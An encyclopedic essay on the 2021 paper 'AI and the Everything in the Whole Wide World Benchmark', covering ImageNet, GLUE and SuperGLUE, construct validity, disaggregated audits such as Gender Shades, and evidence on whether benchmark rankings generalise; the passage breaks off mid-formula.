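# "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark": the 2021 critique of general AI benchmarks

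## The paper and the benchmarks it criticises

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a shared test, with a fixed set of data and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare their systems. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no such test can measure general ability in vision or language, so high scores cannot show progress towards it. Their main examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of exercises on English sentences. The title comes from a 1974 *Sesame Street* book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that promises everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms such as "The Carrot Room", then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. The authors think a finite test covers "language understanding" about as well as the museum covers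 the world. Researchers still cite the paper because the practice it criticises has outlived both tests. Developers still announce systems with a handful of scores, and many readers still treat those scores as a measure of general ability.

### Authors and publication

Inioluwa Deborah Raji worked at the Mozilla Foundation and the University of California, Berkeley. Emily M. Bender and Amandalynne Paullada were in the linguistics department of the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna and Remi Denton were at Google Research. Denton signed the paper as Emily Denton and now publishes as Remi Denton. The five had already written *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine-learning researchers build and use datasets.

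An early version of the paper appeared at a workshop of NeurIPS 2020, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Raji and colleagues already used the museum analogy and the same case studies, but the workshop abstract does not contain the term "construct validity", the central charge in the 2021 abstract. The next year NeurIPS opened a separate track for work on data and evaluation. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, Vanschoren and Yeung complained that many researchers test on whatever data is convenient, and cited a survey by the same five authors on the problems biased data causes. They reported in a follow-up post that the track accepted 174 of 484 submissions over two rounds. The paper is not on the first-round list that Vanschoren, Xenochristou and Yeung posted; it was accepted in the second round, which closed in late August 2021. Its acknowledgements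 thank Sam Bowman and Julian Michael, two of GLUE's creators, among others, for comments on drafts.

### Benchmark, task, metric

A *task* is a particular specification of a problem. Raji and colleagues borrow the idea of a task as a mapping from inputs to outputs from the computational linguist David Schlangen. A researcher can specify the mapping with a description in words, a dataset of inputs paired with correct outputs, or both. Machine-learning researchers rely on the dataset. A *metric* is a rule that summarises a system's performance on one or more tasks as a single number. A *benchmark* is a combination of one or more datasets and a metric that a research community has adopted for comparing methods. The best score so far on a benchmark is called the *state of the art*.

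*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a photograph that shows both a strawberry and an apple but is labelled only "strawberry". A system given the image returns up to five guesses from a list of 1,000 categories, and its answer counts as correct if "strawberry" is among them. The task is to name what is in the picture, but the ImageNet dataset represents it with more than a million pictures that have only one label each.

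In one GLUE item, the system must decide whether one sentence entails another. The first sentence reports that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer at 44. The second states that Christopher Reeve had an accident. The correct answer is no, because the first sentence does not support the second, although Reeve did have a famous accident. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) give this example in *SuperGLUE*. It comes from a task whose data is used in both GLUE and its successor, SuperGLUE.

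### ImageNet

ImageNet is the name of both a database and a contest. Deng and colleagues launched the database in *ImageNet* (2009) with 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy. They aimed to fill most of WordNet's 80,000 concepts with an average of 500 to 1,000 images each. By August 2014, the database held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories.

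The contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017 on a much smaller list of 1,000 categories, 120 of them dog breeds. An "ImageNet score" nearly always means a score on this contest's classification task. From 2012 the task offered 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation (tuning a system before the test) and 100,000 for testing, with the test labels hidden. The organisers found candidate pictures through search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to vote on whether each picture showed the intended object. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

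The metric is the top-5 error. For image *i* and guess *j*, let *d*<sub>ij</sub> be 0 if the guess matches the label and 1 if it does not. Over *N* test images,

error = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> min<sub>j</sub> *d*<sub>ij</sub>

which is simply the share of images on which every guess misses. The five guesses are there because each picture has only one label, however many objects it shows, and a system has no way to know which object the annotators had in mind. In the early years the organisers also scored the first guess alone, and tried a version that punished confusing a dog with a ship more than confusing two breeds of dog. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 they kept the top-5 error only.

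The ImageNet contest had the modest stated goal of working out what photographs contain, so that software can retrieve and label them. In 2009 Deng and colleagues had presented the database as a resource for image search and "image understanding", and as training and benchmarking data. Raji and colleagues also quote two larger claims about ImageNet: the 2009 description of it as "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world", and a later remark by Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, that it was an "attempt to map the entire world of objects".

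### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE's claim to generality is in its name, General Language Understanding Evaluation. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled it from nine existing English datasets.

| Task | Training / test examples | What the system must decide | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 8,500 / 1,000 | Is this sentence grammatical? | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | 67,000 / 1,800 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | accuracy |
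| MRPC | 3,700 / 1,700 | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | accuracy and F1 |
| QQP | 364,000 / 391,000 | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | 7,000 / 1,400 | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| MNLI | 393,000 / 20,000 | Does one sentence entail the other, contradict it, or neither? | accuracy |
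| QNLI | 108,000 / 5,700 | Does this Wikipedia sentence contain the answer to the question? | accuracy |
| RTE | 2,500 / 3,000 | Does one sentence entail the other? | accuracy |
| WNLI | 634 / 146 | Does the sentence entail a copy with a noun in place of its pronoun? | accuracy |

Wang and colleagues, who created GLUE, count two single-sentence tasks, three similarity tasks and four inference tasks, and they repeat this count in a short version of their paper. Raji and colleagues give two, two and four, undercounting the similarity tasks by one. The error barely affects their argument that the nine tasks are a narrow sample of what people do with language.

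To enter, a researcher runs a system on the test sentences and uploads its answers to a website, at most twice a day. The site scores each task and averages the nine results with equal weight. Where a task has two metrics, it averages those first. The creators' best baseline scored 70.0 overall, with results ranging from 33.6 on CoLA to 90.4 on SST-2. The CoLA score is a Matthews correlation multiplied by 100, a scale on which uninformed guessing earns 0. On WNLI, no baseline beat the policy of always giving the more common answer, which requires no reading, so the creators used that policy's accuracy, 65.1, as one of the nine scores.

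Wang and colleagues wrote that their goal was to spur the development of "generalizable" systems, which work on more than a single task or type of text. They therefore included several tasks with little training data, where they expected systems that applied knowledge from the larger datasets to outperform systems that learned each task separately. They also wrote 550 sentence pairs by hand to test particular phenomena such as double negation, excluded these from the main score, and warned readers to treat results on them with caution.

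SuperGLUE followed in 2019, after systems had overtaken the estimated human score on GLUE. It has eight tasks: four in question answering, two in inference, one on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and one on what a pronoun refers to. Training sets range from 250 examples to about 101,000, and the score is again a plain average. Wang and colleagues wanted "a simple, hard-to-game measure of progress" towards general-purpose language technology for English. They put out a public call for tasks, received about 30 proposals, and dropped many over licences, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. They then discarded those that were too easy for a baseline system or too hard for people without extensive training. Raji and colleagues mistakenly attribute the 30 proposals and the licensing filter to GLUE instead of SuperGLUE.

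### The Common Task Framework

Both benchmarks follow a plan that predates them. In 1969 John R. Pierce, an engineer and vice-president at Bell Labs, attacked research on automatic speech recognition as a waste of money and a hopeless aim, because speech depends so much on context. (The 2021 text calls him Wendell Pierce, but Raji and colleagues had his name right in the workshop version.) He thought researchers were deceived by the glamour of theory and ought to look at actual performance.

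In the 1980s, Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, and Fred Jelinek at IBM promoted what he called the Common Task Framework. The statistician David Donoho summarises the framework in three parts: a public training set with correct labels, a group of enrolled competitors who try to learn the same prediction rule from it, and a referee who runs each submitted rule on test data that no competitor has seen and reports the score. IBM gave its copy of the Canadian Hansard, the record of parliament in English and French, to the US standards institute NIST, which could then act as a neutral referee for machine translation. Researchers who once got new results twice a year could now evaluate an idea every hour. Breakthroughs were still rare, but anyone could see small gains accumulate.

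Transcription and translation suited this arrangement because people wanted both jobs done, whatever they thought about intelligence. The designer of such a test mainly has to check whether the test recordings or documents resemble those the system will process in use. Raji and colleagues object that later researchers kept the same testing methods, including hidden test labels, but used them to measure performance "in the abstract", with no outside job to check the test against. That objection fits GLUE better than ImageNet, whose organisers named photo retrieval as a use. But few people who quoted ImageNet scores as a milestone for computer vision were thinking about that use.

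### Construct validity

"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" describes this as a problem of *construct validity*, which is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Suppose the written exam for a driving licence has clear questions on road signs and stopping distances, is marked without error, and gives the same result when a candidate sits it twice. The exam is then reliable, and a good measure of whether someone knows the rules of the road. But if the licensing office granted licences on the exam alone, it would be treating the score as a measure of driving, which the quality of the marking could not justify. Some of the candidates may drive very well, but the exam is poor evidence of whether they do.

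Raji and colleagues make the same kind of complaint about "general" benchmarks, their term (usually in quotation marks) for tests that creators or users present as measuring a broad ability. They can grant that top-5 error correctly reports the share of test photographs that a system gets wrong and still deny that it measures visual understanding. Their claim is about evidence and leaves open how capable any particular system is. Such disputes are hard to settle, and Raji and colleagues quote Samuel Bowman and George Dahl, who knew of "no simple test" that would determine whether a benchmark is a valid measure of a model's ability.

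### What the paper covers

"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" has a narrower subject than its title suggests. It sets aside artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with something like the full range of human abilities, and examines general ability within one faculty, such as vision or language, which it calls the more immediate and logically prior question. The boundary is not perfectly clean, since its list of things that a dataset cannot capture also includes "domain-independent reasoning". The paper considers only benchmarks made of datasets, so chess, Go and video games appear in its history but hardly at all in its argument. It explicitly does not deny that benchmarks such as ImageNet and GLUE are useful. The thesis is still sweeping within those limits, because if it is correct, a larger or better-chosen dataset would also fail as a measure of general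 ability.

Raji and colleagues discussed general intelligence further in the workshop version, where they described it as the pinnacle of success for part of the research community. They gave the example of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who in 2018 used scores on ImageNet and GLUE, along with results in Go and the video game Dota 2, to argue that "short-term AGI" was possible. In the final version, they only cite Sutskever when remarking that people often treat gains on ImageNet as a sign of progress towards general-purpose AI.

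## The authors' case that no dataset can measure general ability

The rooms of the museum in the *Sesame Street* book follow no plan. One holds carrots, another holds "All the Vegetables in the Whole Wide World Besides Carrots", and Grover finds a big rock in "The Hall of Very, Very Light Things". However many rooms he visits, most of the world is still behind the door marked "Everything Else". Emily Bender loved the book as a child. She recalled in TechTalks' *Why we must rethink AI benchmarks* that she thought of it during an early meeting about people who treat benchmarks as fully representative of the world.

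In its strongest form, Raji and colleagues' argument is that a test score is evidence of a broad ability only if the test's items can represent the rest of what the ability covers. To find such items, a designer needs a theory of which skills make up the ability, or at least a systematic way of choosing among the situations that call for it. ImageNet and GLUE had neither. A high score on either is therefore evidence only of how well a model handles those photographs or sentences, and anything beyond them is a guess. More data would not help, because a larger dataset would still leave out some of what the ability covers.

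### Choice of tasks

ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, which researchers in another field had built for another purpose. The 2009 version of ImageNet drew on twelve of WordNet's branches, five of them groups of animals and the rest ranging from furniture and vehicles to flowers and geological formations. A catalogue of nouns is a reasonable source of labels for a photo library, but nobody compiled this one to cover what people use their eyes for, and it leaves out tasks such as judging how far away the kerb is. ImageNet's creators also inherited words they had not vetted. Raji and colleagues report that Birhane and Prabhu, and separately Crawford and Paglen, found derogatory and offensive categories in the database's "person" branch.

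Wang and colleagues built GLUE from existing datasets because, they explained, language researchers had "implicitly agreed" that these were challenging and interesting. For SuperGLUE, they filtered the proposals they received by licence and format, and also required public training data and a metric that a computer could apply. They excluded tasks that needed specialist knowledge, such as those using medical notes, and the need for an automatic metric ruled out some tasks in which the system has to write text. Each rule is sensible for a public leaderboard, but together they selected for language tasks that are easy to share and mark, which is why Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience". They note that GLUE has no test of pragmatics, the use of context to understand, for example, "it's cold in here" as a request to shut the window.

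"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" contrasts general AI benchmarks with those that computer buyers used from the 1960s. By 1976, the US government was using standard libraries of mock programs to help choose machines, with each program exercising a core function such as file management. The buyers knew what work they wanted done, and the test designers could break that work into parts, but nobody has done the same for "language understanding".

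The two language benchmarks also mix knowledge of language with knowledge of the world. One item in GLUE's hand-written diagnostic set pairs "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" with "I have never seen a hummingbird". The second sentence entails the first, and a reader can work this out from the grammar of negation without knowing anything about birds. A SuperGLUE item gives the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. Answering it requires knowledge of shadows. Raji and colleagues argue that linguistic knowledge is fairly self-contained and carries over from one kind of text to another, whereas world knowledge is open-ended. A few hundred well-chosen sentences might cover English negation fairly well, but it is much harder to see how many questions would cover what people know about the world,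 and some of that knowledge may not be testable in text at all.

A system may also pass such items without using the skill that the designers had in mind. In the workshop version, Raji and colleagues cite experiments on question-answering datasets in which other researchers shuffled the words of a question into nonsense and the models still gave the right answer. The models had evidently learned to match patterns in the data, so their scores were poor evidence that they understood the questions.

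### Missing context

A dataset comes from particular people, places and years, and a label like "visual understanding" hides this. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, tried to trace the 14 million images in ImageNet's autumn 2011 release to their countries of origin. Among those they could place, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. (Raji and colleagues print 1.2% for India. They also attach to ImageNet a figure of 60% from a handful of Western countries, which Shankar and colleagues gave for a different collection, Open Images.)

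The skew affected what a system learned. Shankar and colleagues asked workers in Hyderabad to find pictures online that matched given labels and showed a community they belonged to. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to mislabel the pictures of bridegrooms as chain mail, a kind of armour, and labelled others as cloth, academic gowns or vestments. The workers also struggled to find pictures of people from their own communities that matched "infielder", a position in baseball. The ImageNet contest was unlikely to expose the problem, because its test photographs came from the same sources as its training photographs.

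ImageNet's creators tried to widen the collection by translating their search terms into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Raji and colleagues cite a later study in which de Vries and colleagues found that Hindi searches would have produced a very different dataset, even for an everyday word like "spice". ImageNet's photographs also tend to show the object in the middle of the frame, unlike most things a person sees while walking down a street.

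GLUE's tasks are all in English, and in the workshop version Raji and colleagues suggest that the acronym should have stood for "General Linguistic Understanding of English". The complaint about the name is fair, though SuperGLUE's creators did include "for English" in their stated goal.

All this is good evidence that the two benchmarks are lopsided samples, but weaker evidence that no dataset can measure general ability, since another team could collect photographs in Hyderabad or write test sentences in Hindi.

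### How researchers and companies use the scores

Bender told TechTalks that claims about a benchmark grow as people repeat them. The benchmark's creators name it after an ability, where she would prefer a description like "classification of photographs taken from XYZ sources into N classes", with a note on who did the labelling. Other researchers then tune their systems to the data but report their results under the broad name. Press offices and journalists repeat the name without defining it, and readers take "understanding" to mean what it means for people.

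Raji and colleagues' example of the final stage is a Microsoft blog post from January 2021. Microsoft announced that its language model DeBERTa had scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE, against an estimated 89.8 for humans, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". The critics quote that sentence but leave out the next, in which Microsoft concedes that the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding. Microsoft adds that people are very good at using what they know from old tasks to solve a new one with little or no demonstration, a central part of general ability in which its model fell short. The caveat makes the post more honest than the quotation suggests. It also supports the critics, because the model had passed the human score on a test of general language understanding without, in its makers' view, having that ability.

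Two other complaints concern research itself. The first is that chasing the top score produces dull work. *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) examined one year of papers from a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 148 that reported experiments, only one interpreted its results in the context of the field the data came from. The second complaint is that benchmarks influence which problems and methods researchers pursue. In the 1960s, chess drew AI researchers towards the search methods that win at chess, at the expense of other problems. Raji and colleagues think ImageNet and GLUE have similarly favoured very large models trained on very large datasets.

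These complaints bear only indirectly on whether the tests measure what people say they measure. A valid test could also lead to dull papers, and letting benchmarks steer research can turn out well. The workshop version calls the concentration on shared benchmarks "incredibly productive" for the most part and credits ImageNet with making the deep-learning boom possible. The complaints matter because choosing the wrong test does more harm when a whole field follows its score.

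### Averages

The single number at the top of a leaderboard is also a problem, because anyone who averages accuracy across datasets assumes that a percentage point is worth the same in each. Wagstaff called that comparability "a mirage" because the metrics have the same range but not the same meaning. She pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for a botanist sorting irises, while someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat might want 99% or more.

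GLUE's score is a plain mean of nine task scores. A system's mean rises by 1 point whether it gains 9 points on one task and nothing on the other eight, or 1 point on every task. A reader who sees only the leaderboard's headline number therefore cannot tell a broad improvement from a narrow one, which is the difference that matters most in a test of *general* ability.

Two of GLUE's baseline systems had the same average score, 63.9, but different strengths. One was a simple network trained separately on each task, and the other was a pre-trained system called InferSent. The simple network scored 15.7 to InferSent's 4.5 on judging whether sentences are grammatical. InferSent led by the same margin, 75.6 to 64.4, on rating how similar two sentences are. A linguist and a search engine designer would therefore choose different systems. GLUE's website shows the separate task scores but ranks systems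 by their average. SuperGLUE also weights tasks equally because, Wang and colleagues wrote, they were "lacking a fair criterion" for any other weights.

Standard benchmarks still combine tasks and metrics into a single score and a leaderboard, according to *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026). Its examples include ImageNet, GLUE and the newer MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models.

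### What the authors propose instead

Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful, but want each one to cover a concrete task in a stated context. In the workshop version, they give benchmarks two jobs: comparing systems easily and checking that a system does better than a naive baseline. For broader questions, they recommend older, less fashionable methods.

- A *test suite* is a set of items that someone writes to cover the kinds of input the system should handle, such as reviews with each type of negation. Ordinary test data contains these only as often as they happen to turn up.
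- An *audit* uses a test set with balanced groups, for instance equal numbers of reviews by writers of different backgrounds, to find out whether the system serves some of them worse.
- *Adversarial testing* looks for pairs of nearly identical reviews where the system gets one right and the other wrong.
- In *error analysis*, people read the mistakes and look for a pattern. They may discover that sarcasm trips the system up.
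- *Disaggregated analysis* reports the score for each group separately as well as for the whole.
- *Counterfactual analysis* changes one detail, such as a word for the reviewer's religion, and checks whether the verdict changes with it.
- *Ablation* removes one component of the system, or one part of its training data, and measures what is lost.

Such results are hard to turn into a ranking, which the authors regard as an advantage. They also recommend measuring properties that test scores don't reflect, such as how much energy and memory a system needs.

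These methods also use finite data, but they escape the criticism because they serve mainly to find failures, and a failure can disprove a general claim even if the test data isn't a representative sample. Correctly labelled bridegrooms from Ohio, however many, could not establish that a classifier recognises bridegrooms everywhere, but the bridegrooms in chain mail are enough to refute that claim.

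### A worked example: Gender Shades

The authors' model of an audit with disaggregated results is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries chosen to balance men and women and darker and lighter skin. A dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels on a standard six-point scale. The researchers then ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of faces each product got wrong.

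| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A buyer who saw only the first column might think Microsoft's product good enough for general use, but it misjudged one darker-skinned woman in five while making no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poorer photographs from some African parliaments explained the difference. They found much the same pattern in the South African portraits alone, which were of consistently good quality.

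The overall figure also depends on who is in the sample. In IJB-A, a US government collection of faces, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. If the parliamentary sample had the same proportions, the same four Microsoft error rates would have averaged about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

The breakdown showed the companies which errors to fix. All three released new versions within seven months, and when *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test, their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The timing suggests that the publicity contributed, but nobody can be sure how much. *Actionable Auditing* also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. Amazon's product had an overall error rate of 8.66% but got 31.37% of darker-skinned women wrong;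 for Kairos the figures were 6.60% and 22.50%.

Gender Shades is itself a small benchmark, with one task, two gender labels, and posed portraits from six countries. It works because Buolamwini and Gebru limited their claims to this task and data, and because they knew in advance which groups they wanted to compare.

### Does the argument cover every dataset?

The paper argues that ImageNet and GLUE do not measure general ability in vision or language. It also makes the stronger claim that no dataset could, because general capabilities "cannot be adequately embodied in data-defined benchmarks".

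Most of the evidence supports only the moderate claim. WordNet's nouns, the licensing rules and the American photographs were all choices that other people could make differently. In the workshop version, Raji and colleagues move straight to the stronger claim when they write that the gap between actual and ideal practice "illuminates the infeasibility of true general benchmarks". But the flaws of existing benchmarks don't show that a better one is impossible. Raji and colleagues also grant in that version that GLUE's diagnostic set partly meets their standard, since it covers well-studied features of language that plausibly make up a good part of a closed domain. They object to its two open-ended categories, "common sense" and "world knowledge".

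The strong claim does not follow from the museum analogy's suggestion that a dataset is finite and the world is not, either. Unlike a museum of everything, a test only has to sample what it covers. A history exam with four questions can fairly grade a year's work. A pollster who draws 1,000 voters at random can estimate a party's support to within about three percentage points, 19 times out of 20, and the size of the electorate makes almost no difference, whether it is five million or five hundred million.

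What the pollster and the examiner have is a defined population. The pollster knows who counts as a voter, and the examiner has a syllabus. The equivalent for a general ability would be a weighted sum over all the tasks that call for it:

ability = Σ<sub>t</sub> *w*<sub>t</sub> *s*<sub>t</sub>

Here *s*<sub>t</sub> is the system's score on task *t*, and *w*<sub>t</sub> is that task's share of the total. The shares add up to 1. If a tester draws tasks at random in proportion to their shares, the plain average of the scores is a fair estimate of the sum, and it improves as the sample grows. For "language understanding", however, nobody has the list of tasks or their shares. Translating contracts could be one task, or one for every pair of languages and every branch of law, and it could count for more or less than noticing that a friend is being sarcastic. The ranking of systems depends on these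 choices. A little extra weight on grammar would put GLUE's simple network ahead of InferSent, while a little extra on sentence similarity would reverse the order.

The best support for the claim that no dataset can measure general ability is that there is no population of tasks for a dataset to represent. Careful construction would not fix this, and neither would a larger dataset. Competition makes the problem worse, because GLUE's entrants knew its nine tasks in advance and had training data for each. Hidden test labels stop entrants from memorising the answers, but not from building a system that specialises in those tasks.

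A benchmark designer could respond by defining a population of tasks and sampling from it, such as the requests that people send to a chatbot in a given month or the written work of a list of occupations. The average score would then be a sound estimate of performance on that population. Raji and colleagues could accept such a test as the kind of scoped benchmark they recommend. The remaining dispute would be over whether performance on a month of chatbot requests counts as "general ability", which may be partly a disagreement about terminology if the population is broad enough.

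A broad reading of a score can be justified by prediction as well as by sampling. Universities rely on entrance exams without listing every task that a degree involves, because they expect the results to predict how students will do later. A benchmark with arbitrary contents could likewise be useful evidence of general ability if systems that do well on it also do well on tests that look nothing like it. The workshop version concedes that scores on large benchmarks like ImageNet predict scores on others well, but Raji and colleagues attribute this to overlap in the datasets' contents.

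## The case that benchmark scores do track general progress

Defenders of benchmarks argue that systems that do better on tests such as ImageNet or GLUE also do better on other tests, so the scores reflect more than performance on the particular items tested. They rarely claim that either benchmark is a well-chosen sample of anything. Raji and colleagues' explanation is that the tests agree because their contents overlap. If so, the agreement should weaken as the tests become less alike, which researchers can check.

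### A second ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set, following the original process as closely as they could. They collected new photographs that had been uploaded to the image-hosting site Flickr in roughly the same years as the originals, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original labelling instructions. The new set had 10,000 images in the same 1,000 categories, and they used it to test models from a decade of research.

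Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The model that had led the old test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% on its first guess. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which wiped out about five years of progress. But the order of the models barely changed. The one in 21st place came 21st again, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular, stayed 64th. A straight line fits the results well:

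new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The slope shows that the latest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. Many researchers had suspected that years of competition had fitted models to the quirks of the old test photographs, in which case the latest models should have lost the most.

Recht and colleagues traced the drop to the choice of pictures. They built three test sets from the same pool, all correctly labelled, which differed in how much the workers had agreed that the object was there. On the pictures with the most agreement, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. On the set designed to match the original's level of agreement, they scored 11.8 points lower. A detail of data cleaning could therefore change accuracy by 14 points, about the whole range among the networks that came after AlexNet. This is a serious problem for treating a score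 of 83% as a fact about machine vision, but less of a problem for using scores to choose between two networks.

A simple model shows how every score can fall without changing the order. Suppose each image has a difficulty *τ*, each system has a skill *s*, and the system is right with probability Φ(*s* − *τ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², then

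accuracy = Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(1 + *σ*²))

A harder test has a larger *μ* and lowers every score, but the system with more skill, *s*, still comes first. Recht and colleagues offer this model only as an illustration. Its assumption that a single skill determines performance on both tests is mild when both involve the same task on Flickr photographs from the same categories.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, discuss an experiment by Salaudeen and Hardt, who took six leading algorithms from the ImageNet years and trained them from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy pictures from the web that resembles ImageNet in little except size. The algorithms showed gains similar to those on ImageNet. Moritz Hardt concludes, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, that rankings are the "primary scientific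 export" of benchmarks, because accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets.

Hardt does not extend this to language models. Developers train them on different and mostly undisclosed text, so one model's training data may include far more questions like those on the test than another's. When a benchmark merges results from many tasks into one ranking, adding a weak model can also change the order of the leaders. A plain average like GLUE's avoids this problem because each system's score is independent of the others. The best evidence for stable rankings is therefore about ImageNet, and little of it applies to GLUE's successors.

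### A guide or a certificate

Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, uses the Recht result to distinguish two uses of a benchmark score. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo calls a benchmark a compass when researchers use it to find out whether a change improved their model, and a certificate when someone uses it to decide whether a system is fit for use. A compass only has to rank models correctly, whereas a certificate needs scores that are meaningful in absolute terms. A team that follows a misleading score wastes a training run, but if a regulator clears a system that isn't ready, the public suffers. A company in doubt can run a pilot first, but a regulator often cannot.

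Koyejo thinks critics and defenders of benchmarks talk past each other because they have different uses in mind. Koyejo says critics start from a real misuse, treating a score as a certificate, and generalise to "benchmarks are broken", and cites the 2021 paper as the canonical statement of that argument.

The paper doesn't support this reading. Raji and colleagues call the effective development of benchmarks "critical to progress in machine learning". They also object to marketing that presents a tool for selecting algorithms as a promise about product performance, a distinction very close to Koyejo's own. Koyejo is wrong, though, to say the critics were never really attacking the compass. They argue that general benchmarks steer the field towards narrow targets and fail as "effective measures of progress".

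"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" mainly disputes the claim that researchers who climb the leaderboard are getting closer to general vision or general language understanding, a claim that doesn't fit neatly into either category. Stable rankings show that a benchmark orders models consistently, but they can't show whether that order reflects general ability. Koyejo concedes much of this, writing that a benchmark's use as a guide has to be justified and that a distorted benchmark can lead a whole field in the wrong direction.

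### Do ImageNet gains carry over to other images?

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested whether networks that do better on ImageNet also do better on other image datasets. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, they tried 16 networks on 12 datasets of food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets, textures, scenes and other subjects. When they froze each ImageNet-trained network and trained only a simple classifier on its output, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the 12 datasets was 0.99. When they continued training the whole network on the new images, the correlation was 0.96. It fell to 0.55 when they trained the same designs from scratch, without ImageNet images.

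Kornblith and colleagues got the 0.99 correlation only after retraining every network with the same settings. With the versions that developers had released, the correlation for frozen networks was low and not statistically significant. Some developers had used training tricks that made the frozen networks much worse at other tasks but changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, so a researcher watching only the leaderboard would have had no reason to drop them.

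Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, noticed that all 12 datasets came from the web, often through the same kind of keyword search that produced ImageNet. They tested 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six datasets that specialists had built for a practical purpose. (Ludwig Schmidt also worked on the second ImageNet test and commented on drafts of the 2021 paper.) The table shows the gain on each dataset that went with a 10-point gain on ImageNet, among networks with ImageNet accuracies above 70%. All scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

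| Dataset | What the network must do | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | classify proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | identify wild animals | 1.1 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | detect skin cancer | 0.5 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | diagnose diseased plants | 0.2 |
| APTOS 2019 Blindness | grade eye damage from diabetes | 0.1 |
| EuroSAT | classify satellite images | 0.0 |

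At least on the eye images, the networks still had room to improve, so a performance ceiling does not explain the small gains. More training data, larger images and artificial changes of colour and shape all raised scores, and the winning entry in a public contest scored higher still. With these improvements, ResNet-152 did no better than the smaller ResNet-50, although it is the better network on ImageNet.

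Across the range from AlexNet upwards, networks that were better on ImageNet tended to be better at the practical tasks. The benchmark seems to have been a good guide in its early years and a poorer one later. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found a similar change when it relabelled ImageNet's own photographs. Accuracy on the original labels and accuracy on the improved labels rose together among the weaker half of the models, but the two were less closely correlated among the best.

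These results fit the overlap explanation fairly well, since agreement was near perfect for pictures from the web and mostly weak for pictures from clinics, fields and satellites. The exception is microscope images of proteins, which look nothing like ImageNet pictures but showed the largest gain in the table, so some of what researchers learned from ImageNet was evidently useful for unrelated work.

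### Scores that rise together

Language models allow a broader version of the same check, because one model can attempt a history exam, a programming problem and a puzzle about everyday life without retraining. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. His approach to analyzing such data is now standard in psychology, and researchers also apply it to models.

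1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescale the columns so that they all have the same average and spread.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.
3. Find the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. This is the first principal component.

If all *K* tests correlate equally with one another, at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is

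share = (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

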